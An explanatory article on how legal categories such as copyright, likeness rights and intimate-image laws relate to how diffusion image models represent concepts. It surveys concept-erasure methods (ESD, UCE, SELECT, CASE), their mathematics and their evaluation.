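# Legal categories of protected content and how AI image models represent them

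## What the law protects and what an image model learns

Text-to-image generators turn a written description, or prompt, into a picture. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Developers train them on enormous collections of captioned pictures, so the models can produce a painter's style, a film character, a celebrity's face or a naked body. Several areas of law restrict what people may do with such pictures. In response, developers and researchers have tried to remove particular content from the models or block it before it reaches the user. How far these measures can satisfy the law depends on whether a legal category, such as "infringing copy" or "intimate image shared without consent", corresponds to anything inside the model.

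### Three bodies of law

Copyright protects original expression but not ideas. The US statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Subject matter of copyright*, covers "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression" and excludes any idea, procedure or method of operation. A model jury instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, also excludes facts, such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory. Anyone may therefore draw a cartoon mouse, but a particular drawing of Mickey Mouse has an owner who controls copies for as long as the copyright lasts. To find infringement, a US court quoted at the start of *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) required "substantial similarity" between the two works and that copying caused the similarity. Someone who creates the same picture independently has not infringed.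 US law also excuses some copying as "fair use", depending on factors such as the purpose of the copy and its effect on the market for the original. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, stresses that the usual tests for substantial similarity are subjective and that no simple formula captures them.

Likeness rights protect identifiable people. In the United States they come mostly from state law, usually as a "right of publicity" over the commercial use of a person's name, face or voice. Other countries provide similar protection through privacy or personality rights. These rights are separate from copyright, but both can apply to the same picture. When Disney licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI for its video generator Sora, the deal excluded actors' likenesses and voices, according to Bloomberg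 Law's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025).

Two kinds of law restrict sexual images of adults, for different reasons. Obscenity law concerns the audience and the work as a whole. Under the US Supreme Court's test in Miller v. California (1973), a work is obscene only if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Plenty of nude images are clearly not obscene under this test. Intimate-image laws protect the person in the picture by forbidding people to share sexual images of someone who has not consented, and newer ones, such as the US Take It Down Act of 2025, also cover realistic fakes.

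### From a prompt to a picture

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, gave the prompt "monkey with hat walking" to Stable Diffusion, an openly released model with 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model's design comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

The text encoder, a language network, turns each word of the prompt into a vector, or list of numbers. Meanwhile the program fills a small grid with random noise. Rombach and colleagues used this grid as a compressed stand-in for the picture because removing noise from full-size images took a lot of computing power. A second network takes the noisy grid and the word vectors and estimates which part of the grid is noise. The program subtracts some of that estimate and repeats the process, which Tang and colleagues did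 for 30 steps. A decoder then expands the clean grid into a full-size picture of a monkey in a hat.

The network acquires this skill from a simple exercise. Developers take a real picture with its caption, add a known amount of noise, and adjust the parameters so that the network's estimate comes closer to the noise they added. In symbols, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2$$

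where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy grid at step $t$, $y$ the caption, $\tau$ the text encoder and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate. Picture, caption and noise are the only ingredients.

The words enter through layers that perform cross-attention. Each position in the grid produces a vector called a query, and each word produces two, a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key and turns the results into weights:

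$$M = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, $d$ is the length of each vector, and the softmax function makes the weights at each position add up to one. Each position then receives the weighted average of the words' values. The word "hat" tends to have a large weight at positions where the hat is forming.

Because the weights tie words to places in the image, researchers can draw them as a map. Tang and colleagues added up the weights over all layers and steps, then compared each noun's map with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. On realistic prompts the overlap score reached 64.8 out of 100, against 20.4 for a map that covered the whole image. That is good evidence of a correlation. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) intervened on the weights in Imagen, a Google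 model. When they changed "lemon cake" to some other cake and reused the old weights, the composition stayed the same. Reusing only the random starting noise produced an almost unrelated picture. The early steps settle most of the layout. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" but kept the bicycle's weights through every step, the model drew a bicycle.

Newer generators have partly moved away from this design. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the current pattern, in which words and image patches form a single sequence and every element can draw on every other. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that FLUX.1 and Z-Image work this way, while a third model in the study, Infinity-2B, predicts the picture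 from coarse to fine instead of removing noise. A finding about cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion may therefore not carry over to a current model, although the inputs are still text and image data.

### Concepts, and when they come apart

Concept erasure is a family of techniques that change a trained model, or how it runs, so that it no longer produces a named concept. In this field, a concept is anything a prompt can name, such as an artist, a person, a character, an object or nudity. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of the field by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), also includes abstractions such as "freedom". The techniques generally rely on the assumption that concepts are at least partly separate inside the model.

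A concept has a separable representation if one can change it and leave the others as they were. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, made this exact. Suppose a prompt fixes a style and a subject. The two are separable if the model's representation $R$ of the prompt splits into a sum,

$$R(\text{style}, \text{subject}) = R_1(\text{style}) + R_2(\text{subject})$$

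with each part in its own fixed set of directions. One can then take "a portrait of mathematician", discard whatever lies along the style directions, and put in what "Fauvism style" has there. The mathematician should stay and the brushwork should change. To find the directions, Wang and colleagues compared prompts that differ in one concept only. For sex, "a man" and "a woman" were enough.

Wang and colleagues show that the sum exists only if the visible effects of one concept do not depend on the value of the other. This condition can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Their counterexample is sex and species. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no visual feature means "male" across both species, and their editing method failed on this pair.

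An image model may link concepts that could in principle be separated, which is called entanglement. When Tang and colleagues prompted a model for "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the shed it generated was plainly not clean. When they kept the layout fixed and changed only the shovel's adjective, "metallic" turned the shed grey and "wooden" turned it to wood. Similar objects also interfere with each other. Over 1,000 prompts that each named two objects, both appeared 52% of the time when they were of the same kind, like a giraffe and a zebra, and 61% of the time otherwise. Tang and colleagues note that entanglement isn't always a fault, since rusty shovels tend to be found in rusty places. It becomes a fault when someone wants to remove the rust without changing the shed.

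### What the pixels leave out

Wang and colleagues define concepts as information that matters to both the image and its caption. "Contains a mathematician" is a concept under this definition, but "pixel 14 is red" is not, because nobody writes captions like that. Most of the facts that decide a legal case, such as whether there was a licence or a signed release, don't qualify either. A caption could mention them, but they don't change how the picture looks.

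The central difference between the two systems of classification is that a legal category depends on how an image relates to something outside it, such as an earlier work, a person, that person's consent, an audience or a purpose, while a model's representation is calculated from text and pixels. *What Colour are your bits?* (mskala, 2004), an essay on copyright and computing, uses "Colour" for the attributes of a file that matter in law but that nobody can find by inspecting the file. In one example, a friend of the writer "recorded" John Cage's silent composition 4'33" by having a software synthesizer play another piece at zero volume. The file was bit-for-bit identical to one that anybody could make from a string of zeroes, and differed only in its origin. In a more serious example, a photograph of two people having sex does not show whether they consented to the sex or to the photograph.

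Darth Vader, a more recent example, was among the characters in the Disney licence, according to The Business Standard's *Make your own Mickey Mouse clip*. Сизов (2026) reports in *Midjourney* that he also appears in the lawsuit that Disney and Universal brought in 2025 against Midjourney, which has its own image generator. Midjourney argues that fair use covers its training on such characters. Moon (2026) reported in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court* that the dispute was still running in July 2026, when Midjourney asked the court to make the studios disclose their own use of AI.

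Suppose a Sora user, under the terms Disney announced, and a Midjourney user typed the same prompt and got pixel-identical pictures of Vader (a single frame, in Sora's case). The copyright owner permitted the first picture but not the second. Whether the second infringes is for a court to decide, and the decision will depend on licences, copying and fair use, none of which is visible in the picture. A program that receives only the prompt and the pixels would get identical inputs in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, and more training data or a larger network would not change that. The date also matters, because the licence was to run for three years and an identical frame made after that would need some other permission. What people do with the picture matters too. Bogen and colleagues think it unlikely that someone who generates a Mickey Mouse and keeps it private would be held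 liable.

Pixels can show that a figure closely resembles Vader, that a face looks like a particular actor's, or that certain body parts are bare. Each of these is part of some legal test, but pixels can't supply the rest of the test. A developer can try to add the missing information separately, for example with a list of licensed characters or a register of people who have consented. mskala was sceptical of the equivalent for copied files, because a tag that states a file's status is just more data, which anyone can strip off. A register on a company's own servers is harder to remove, but someone still has to enter correct information in it.

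### Removal and suppression

Taking something out of a model can mean either removal or suppression. Removal means making a model that the data in question did not influence. In the strict case, developers delete the data and retrain from scratch. Suppression means blocking certain outputs or making them less likely, though the model may still contain the information needed to produce them. Most concept erasure is suppression, and so is an output filter that withholds any finished picture resembling Spider-Man. Bogen and colleagues note that, to work, such a filter probably has to learn what Spider-Man looks like.

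An image model trained without unlicensed pictures can still produce a protected character. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. Bogen and colleagues treat it as a model after perfect removal of unlicensed pictures, because it never had an unlicensed picture of Mickey Mouse to learn from. It still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when prompted for one, apparently because the training set included people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

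Either approach needs a target, which is hard to choose and can be too wide or too narrow. Bogen and colleagues count five mismatches between what people want from these methods and what the methods do. Over-removal means losing lawful content along with the target. To remove Spider-Man, a developer could delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, but the resulting model would be of little use. Under-removal means leaving unlawful content that the chosen target did not cover. If the developer deletes only the copyrighted Spider-Man pictures they find, photographs of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes stay in the training set, and the new model may well learn the character from those. The same attempt can do both. A filter that looks for the red and blue suit would probably block other superheroes in similar colours and miss a pencil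 drawing of Spider-Man.

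## Turning a legal category into something an algorithm can erase

In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, over copyright. Later that year two papers on concept erasure used McKernan's name as a string of text for a program to process. A developer turns a complaint like this into an erased concept in several steps, each of which loses some of the legal content. The developer picks words or pictures to stand for the complaint, picks an anchor (the harmless concept that replaces the target), lists other concepts to preserve, edits the model and tests it.

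### Choosing the target

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needed only an artist's name to erase a style. The artist Kelly McKernan's copyrights cover particular pictures, but erasing the name "Kelly McKernan" targets whatever the model associates with it, which probably includes subjects and habits of colour that nobody owns. Erasing the name also misses any copy of a McKernan picture that users can get with a different prompt. Nor does a name specify which works the artist made or on what terms other people may use them.

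In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) start from a broader principle, that every creator should have the right to opt out of large models for any image they have made. Their main method, however, works on phrases. To erase Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, used the model itself to generate 1,000 pictures from those prompts, and then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the text. Training on these pairs teaches the model to produce an ordinary cat when prompted with "Grumpy Cat". The process uses no creator's images, so it changes what the model produces for a name and does not withdraw any creator's work.

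Working with names has practical advantages. *DyME* (2025) released its benchmark of about 300 fictional characters as a spreadsheet of names, without pictures, to avoid distributing copyrighted material. Names also take little effort to use, and erasing one description of a thing can weaken the model's link between the thing and its proper name. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", one at a time. Before the edits, the tower appeared in 79 of 100 pictures whose prompts named it directly. Across the five edits, the average fell to 38.

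One remedy is to use more words. In *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a language model expands "church" into phrases such as "gothic church" and "church tower", and the method erases random blends of them. It also uses reference pictures, which the image model generates from prompts like "a photo of a church". These pictures show what the model already associates with the word, and none of them come from rights holders.

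A few methods do start from an outside picture. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues describe a variant that erases a single artwork using its own image, and they tested it on Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, which is out of copyright. Few-shot Unlearning, one of the methods in the survey by Xie and colleagues, uses four real images per concept. *Erase but Preserve* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a clean picture of a cartoon character to define the features to remove. This is closer to copyright, which also starts from a work, but the program gets no information about whether the picture is licensed, pirated or in the public domain.

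### Choosing an anchor and a list to preserve

When a concept is erased, someone has to decide what the model should draw in its place. Kumari and colleagues assume that the person erasing the concept supplies this replacement, called an anchor, which should be similar to the target or a broader class that includes it. A prompt for Grumpy Cat then produces a cat, and a prompt for a Van Gogh produces a painting. The law gives little guidance on which anchor to choose. A copyright owner can object to a copy but has no say in what replaces it, so the choice is a product decision.

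The decision is harder for fictional characters. Li, Fu and colleagues note that a distinctive character often has no synonym or natural parent class, and that developers have fallen back on anchors such as an empty prompt or the word "ground". Their own method learns the anchor as a vector, which need not correspond to any word. One part of the training objective keeps the character's rough outline so that the substitute fits the scene. Another part penalises the anchor if it helps reconstruct the fine detail of the reference picture. Users can then set how strongly the anchor replaces the character. Li, Fu and colleagues wanted this control partly because infringement varies with the law and with platform policy, and moderate similarity may be permissible. They address the legal problem more directly than is usual in this literature. However, no legal test determines the strength setting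 or the weights on the two parts of the objective, which they chose by experiment.

The developer also lists concepts to preserve. In an experiment with 1,000 artists, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) erased some of the names and put all the others on this list. Such a list can protect other artists, but it is poorly suited to protecting lawful uses of the target itself, such as criticism, parody or a licensed advertisement. If "a parody of Spider-Man" were on the list, the edit would have to move the vector for "Spider-Man" while holding still the vector for the parody, which presumably lies close to it.

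### Editing by retraining

The method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* is called Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It starts from a statement of which pictures should become rarer:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $c$ the concept, $\theta^*$ the parameters of the original model and $\theta$ those of the edited one. $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the concept applies to the picture. Dividing by this probability makes a picture less likely the better it fits the concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

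A diffusion model doesn't calculate $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ directly. Bayes' rule turns it into a comparison between the pictures the model makes with the concept in the prompt and those it makes without, and the model can express both as noise estimates. That gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\,]$$

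The left side is the edited model's estimate of the noise in the grid $z_t$ at step $t$ when the prompt names the concept. The first term on the right is the original model's estimate with no prompt. The bracket is how much the original model's estimate changes when the prompt names the concept, which gives the direction in which the name steers the picture. The minus sign reverses that direction.

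Suppose that at one position in the grid the original model estimates 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "Kelly McKernan", so the name adds 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the name now lowers the estimate by 0.3. Ordinary image generation does the opposite with a standard technique called classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference in the bracket to make a picture fit its prompt more closely.

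Training uses two copies of the model, one to be adjusted and the frozen original. The first copy partly denoises a picture in response to the concept's name. The original then estimates the noise in that picture twice, with and without the name, and the program combines the two estimates into a target. The program then adjusts the first copy slightly so that its own noise estimate moves towards the target. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues repeated these steps 1,000 times per concept, using one picture each time.

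ESD determines what to erase solely from how a phrase changes the original model's output. If the model associates McKernan's name with red hair, ESD targets red hair just as it targets anything McKernan could own. The results for object classes suggest that what ESD erases can differ from the intended concept, since erasing "church" sometimes removed the crosses and left the buildings.

A developer also has to decide which parameters to retrain and what strength $\eta$ to use. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, and suits a style that people request by name. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity, which should be absent even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity cases that ESD-u removed, from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.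 No statute specifies how much accuracy a developer should give up to remove more nudity.

### Editing with a formula

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues used a method that needs no retraining, Unified Concept Editing (UCE). It changes the matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a word's vector into a key and a value. If $c$ is the text vector and $W^{\text{old}}$ is one of these matrices, the layer computes $W^{\text{old}}c$. UCE replaces $W^{\text{old}}$ with a new matrix $W$, chosen so that the target's vector gives the output that the anchor's vector gave under $W^{\text{old}}$. The anchor was "art" for McKernan and an empty prompt for nudity.

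Let $E$ be the set of concepts to erase and $P$ the set to preserve. For each target $c_i$ with anchor $c_i^*$, the desired output is $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$, which is what the layer used to produce for the anchor. The best $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum is large when an erased concept still produces something other than its anchor's output. The second is large when a preserved concept no longer produces what it did before. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

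$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors together span the whole space. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds a sparse version of UCE, writes the objective with a third term that guarantees the inverse exists. Calculating the new matrices takes less than a minute, and one calculation can handle many names. Later methods, including MACE, combined such formulas with retraining to erase large numbers of concepts.

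Unlike ESD, which generates some images, UCE uses none. Its formula contains only the model's original matrices and the vectors for two lists of phrases and their anchors, so it doesn't include anything a court might compare, such as a painting and its alleged copy.

### A two-dimensional example

The formula is easier to judge with vectors small enough to draw. Let the old matrix be the identity $I$, which leaves every vector as it is. The target is $c = (1, 0)$ and the anchor is $v = (0, 1)$. Many matrices send $c$ to $v$. The one that changes the entries of $I$ least, measured by the sum of squared changes, is

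$$W = I + (v - c)c^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

UCE builds on an earlier method called TIME, which penalises any change to the matrix instead of using a preserve list. As that penalty becomes very small, TIME's solution approaches this same $W$.

Now take a neighbour $b = (0.8, 0.6)$, perhaps another painter whose name the text encoder places near McKernan's. Nobody asked to erase this painter, and nobody thought of protecting them. The new matrix sends $b$ to $(0, 1.4)$. For any vector $x$, the shift is

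$$Wx - x = (v - c)(c^{T}x)$$

so the overlap $c^{T}x$ sets how far $x$ moves. For $b$ the overlap is 0.8, and $b$ moves by 0.8 times the shift that the target itself receives. A vector at right angles to $c$ has an overlap of zero and stays where it was. The other factor is the distance between target and anchor. A more distant anchor makes $v - c$ longer and moves every overlapping neighbour further.

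Putting $b$ on the preserve list helps $b$, but at a cost elsewhere.

| Edit | Target (1, 0) goes to | Neighbour (0.8, 0.6) goes to | Anchor (0, 1) goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest edit | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) |
| UCE, preserving the neighbour | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.33, −0.33) |
| UCE, preserving neighbour and anchor | (0.32, 0.68) | (0.4, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |

In the second row, the edit meets both explicit demands but distorts the anchor, so a user who asks simply for "art" would now get something odd. In the third row, two dimensions can't satisfy all the demands, so the formula produces a compromise that meets none of them exactly, and the target keeps about a third of its original component. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions and leave much more room, but long lists of similar names use it up. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image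 Model* (2025) reports the same kind of leftover in real closed-form edits, which do not fully align the target with its anchor.

The overlap of 0.8 measures how similarly the text encoder represents two phrases, not copying. The edit would change the images generated from a painter's name if the encoder represents that name much like McKernan's, even if the two painters' work looked nothing alike. It would not affect a near-copy generated from an unrelated phrase.

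### Anchors chosen by a language model

Many methods still redirect phrases towards substitutes, according to *VisualErase* (2026). Who chooses the substitute has changed, though. In the 2026 version of *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use a language model for the first step, proposing what they call sibling exclusive concepts, which belong to the same parent category as the target but can't be the same thing. For "cat", their instructions give "dog", "raccoon" and "wolf" as examples.

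SELECT then scores the candidates in two rounds, neither of which requires editing the image model. The first round looks for associations that might bring the target back. Blood, for instance, goes with "red", "wound" and "stain". A second language model fills in blanks in sentences about the candidate $a$ and about the target $c$, and the program computes the ratio

$$U(a, c) = \frac{S(a, c)}{S(c, c)}$$

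where $S(a, c)$ is the average probability that the model fills the blank with one of the target's associated words when the sentence is about $a$. Candidates with low ratios go through. The second round swaps each remaining candidate into ordinary prompts about the target and checks whether the sentences still sound natural. The most natural candidate becomes the anchor, and the runners-up go on the preserve list.

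Zhang and colleagues tested whether the kind of anchor matters by erasing ten concepts with five kinds of anchor and keeping everything else fixed. The suppression and damage scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 1. The examples are the anchors they used for Mickey Mouse.

| Kind of anchor | Example | Suppression of the target | Damage to close neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target | cartoon mouse | 0.04 | 0.01 |
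| Looks similar | Minnie Mouse | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Generic or empty | cartoon character | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sibling | Donald Duck | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Unrelated | ambulance | 0.25 | 0.05 |

As in the two-dimensional example, the most distant anchor suppressed the target most and did the most damage. Sibling anchors suppressed the target slightly more than generic anchors did and caused slightly less damage, but no kind of anchor came close to full suppression in this test.

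The sibling row is strange from a legal point of view, because Disney owns both Mickey Mouse and Donald Duck and would have little reason to welcome the exchange. In the main experiments, SELECT's anchor for Spider-Man was Batman. An automatic classifier still recognised Spider-Man in 18.5% of pictures when the anchor was "ground", and in none when it was Batman, though the preserve lists also differed, so the anchor may not explain the whole difference. A perfect picture of Batman counts as a success by this measure, although it might just give DC grounds to complain instead of Marvel. The list of neighbours to preserve consisted of Marvel's Iron Man and four DC heroes, Superman, Wonder Woman, the Flash and Aquaman, so the method was also protecting the model's ability to draw five more characters that belong to Marvel or DC.

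To erase 100 celebrities, Zhang and colleagues also replaced them with others, including Lupita Nyong'o, Denzel Washington and Sundar Pichai, who have likeness rights of their own. They told the language model not to choose anyone who was also due for erasure, but there is no check on whether the substitutes have agreed. The substitutes for nudity, such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves", are safer.

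These problems come from the definition of a good anchor and could be fixed by changing it. A developer could tell the language model to propose only generic or invented figures, though SELECT's results suggest that this would make suppression somewhat weaker. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that with long lists, one target's ideal neighbour may be another target, because SELECT treats each target separately. For celebrities and artists, they used 100 fixed names instead of individual preserve lists.

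### Activations and newer generators

Another line of work looks for the concept in the outputs of cross-attention layers, called activations. A prompt's text vector stays the same throughout denoising, but the activations also depend on the unfinished picture and so change along the way. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) argues that an edit based on text vectors therefore misses much of how a concept appears during generation.

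They ran the model briefly on six prompts that name the target, recorded the activations, and found the main directions in which these lie. They did the same for concepts to keep. Let $P_F$ be the projection onto the directions to forget, meaning the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying along them, and $P_R$ the projection onto the directions to retain. Their method, CASE, multiplies the key and value matrices by

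$$M = I - P_F(I - P_R)$$

Read from right to left, the formula sets aside whatever belongs to the retained concepts, finds the part of the remainder that lies along the forgotten ones, and subtracts it, without using an anchor. In the earlier example, with $c$ to forget and $b$ to retain, it leaves $b$ unchanged and shrinks $c$ only to $(0.64, 0)$. The operation removes less of a target concept when that concept overlaps more with a retained one.

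In a separate test, Moon, Jun and colleagues trained simple classifiers to spot the target in new prompts. Classifiers that used directions from activations found about five times as many of the relevant prompts as those that used directions from text. As an eraser, CASE had the best combined score in all four categories tested (styles, characters, celebrities and sexual content). The combined score rewards balance. On styles, ESD suppressed the target more thoroughly than CASE but lost more of the other artists' styles.

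The 2023 methods targeted Stable Diffusion's separate cross-attention layers. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* why these methods transfer badly to newer generators. Retraining a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute and often relies on an objective specific to one type of generator. Closed-form edits need little compute but tend to damage the pictures as erasure requests accumulate. Researchers have nevertheless extended erasure to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, as *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) notes, and CASE works on FLUX.1-dev.

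In the newer models, all the text information passes through a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image generator. Kumar and colleagues replace this layer with a network that imitates it but spreads the information over a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. They then find the features that respond to the target's words and disable them. They train the replacement on prompts alone, without the full image model. The method works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, on FLUX and on Infinity, which doesn't use diffusion. On FLUX, it beat the alternatives at removing styles by up to 21 percentage points.

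These methods make erasure more precise and portable, but none takes a licence, a person's consent or the purpose of a picture as input. Only the few that accept a reference image can take a protected work. To respect a licence like Disney's, a developer would have to track its end date separately and erase the words "Darth Vader" when the licence expired.

### Testing the result

Researchers usually test an edited model by prompting it for the target and counting how often an automatic detector finds it. They also prompt for other things to see whether the model can still produce them. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) also used the detector to select the test prompts. ChatGPT wrote a large number of prompts, and the original model generated five images for each. The final test used 200 prompts per concept, all of them prompts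 for which the detector had found the concept in all five images. This is a sensible way to measure a drop, because the detection rate starts close to 100%. But it excludes prompts that produce the concept only occasionally, and those may include the indirect requests that matter in a dispute.

Each detector has its own definition of the category it detects, based on appearance. Moon, Jun and colleagues used a general vision-language model for styles and characters, a celebrity recogniser for faces, and NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, for sexual content. A low count from the celebrity recogniser means that the faces no longer look enough like the celebrity for that program to name them. A court hearing a likeness claim would ask whether people can identify the person, and then perhaps what the picture was for and whether the person had agreed to it.

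*Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) expresses the hope that its approach can help future AI systems comply with legal regulations. It might, but a falling detection rate is weak evidence of compliance unless the detector's test resembles the legal one. One of the closest matches is Kumari and colleagues' test for memorised images, which are training pictures that a model reproduces almost exactly. It compares each new picture with the specific original and counts those whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. This has the form of a copyright comparison between two works, although researchers picked the threshold, and the score does not distinguish the protected parts of the original from the unprotected parts.

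## Where a concept sits in a model and what else changes when it is erased

A developer can erase one artist from a model and leave the others intact only if the model represents that artist at least partly separately from them. To test this, some researchers have counted how many pictures a model needs before it can imitate a style or a face, and some have traced styles and objects to particular layers. Most have erased something and checked what else the model lost.

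### How a concept gets in

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the "imitation threshold", the smallest number of training pictures of a person, or of an artist's work, that lets a model produce recognisable imitations. Measuring it directly would mean training many copies of a model, each on a different number of Van Gogh's pictures. They estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single artist with 100,000 pictures, so they compared different people and artists within the same model instead.

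Verma and colleagues took 400 names in each of four groups (celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists) and estimated how many pictures of each were in the training data of three versions of Stable Diffusion. Only about 60% of the pictures whose captions mention a name show the person or the work, so they checked the pictures with programs that recognise faces and styles. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name, scored how closely these resembled the training pictures, and ordered the names by count. They used a standard statistical method to find the first count at which the scores jumped.

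In Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the jump came at 112 pictures for classical artists, 198 for modern artists, 234 for politicians and 364 for celebrities. In version 2.1, which has a different text encoder and a larger training set, the figures rose to between 185 and 527. All of these are tiny fractions of training sets that contain billions of pictures. The final version of the study, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), covers four models and gives a range of 200 to 700. Some of the earlier figures for artists fall below that range, so its lower end is approximate. To check their estimates, the researchers trained models on new concepts with varying numbers of pictures, and the resulting thresholds were within 10% of the estimates.

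Thandiwe Newton and Cacee Cobb are exceptions. Newton had only 172 pictures under the spelling "Thandiwe", but the model imitated her far better than people with similar counts. The spelling "Thandie Newton" accounted for 12,177 more, and the text encoder represents the two spellings almost identically. Cobb had 706 pictures, but the model still imitated her badly. Only six of them show her alone, and Verma and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble matching a name to the right face in a group. Politicians also had lower imitation thresholds than celebrities, and in a comparison of people with small counts, they had about twice as many solo pictures. If this explanation is right, some entanglement starts in the training data, because the concept rarely appears there by itself.

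Verma and colleagues propose the threshold as evidence in copyright and privacy disputes, since a model trained on fewer pictures of a concept than the threshold should be unable to imitate it. That seems reasonable for a face. It is weaker for copyright, because imitation, as they define it, is different from memorising a particular picture. If an artist has 50 pictures in the training set, that could be too few for the model to imitate the style, but the model could still copy one of them, especially if the training set contains many duplicates of it. The threshold is also an estimate for a whole group, such as art styles, so it can't establish whether a model has learned the style of one artist, like Kelly McKernan.

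### Tracing a style to a layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for the parts of Stable Diffusion that carry information about different features of an image. They used causal tracing, a technique from language model research that compares three runs. In the first, the model generates an image normally from a prompt that asks for a feature such as Van Gogh's style. In the second, the researchers add noise to the vector for "Van Gogh", and the style disappears. The third repeats the second run but replaces one layer's output with that layer's output from the first run. If the style returns, that layer carries information about it.

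Basu and colleagues did this for each of the 70 layers of the denoising network, and separately for the text encoder. They traced objects, styles, colours and actions, and scored each picture automatically by how well it matched the original caption. They left out viewpoint and number because the unedited model often got those wrong.

In the denoising network, the information was spread over many layers, and different kinds of feature depended on different layers. The first self-attention layer, in which positions in the picture draw on one another, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. So, at least on these test captions, the model represents style partly separately from objects. But an artist who wants to opt out needs the model to separate their style from other artists' styles, such as Van Gogh's from Cézanne's, and the tracing did not test that.

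In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject mattered, and it mattered for all four kinds of feature. This makes editing convenient, and Basu and colleagues built a method that rewrites a concept there in under a second. But an artist and an object pass through the same place, so location can't be used to tell them apart.

The cross-attention layers, which some methods in the previous section edit, carried little of the information, apart from one layer that mattered for actions. Much of it was in the self-attention layers and in blocks that process the picture without using the prompt's words. Edits to cross-attention do suppress styles, but presumably by cutting the link between a name and something the model can still draw, rather than by removing the style itself.

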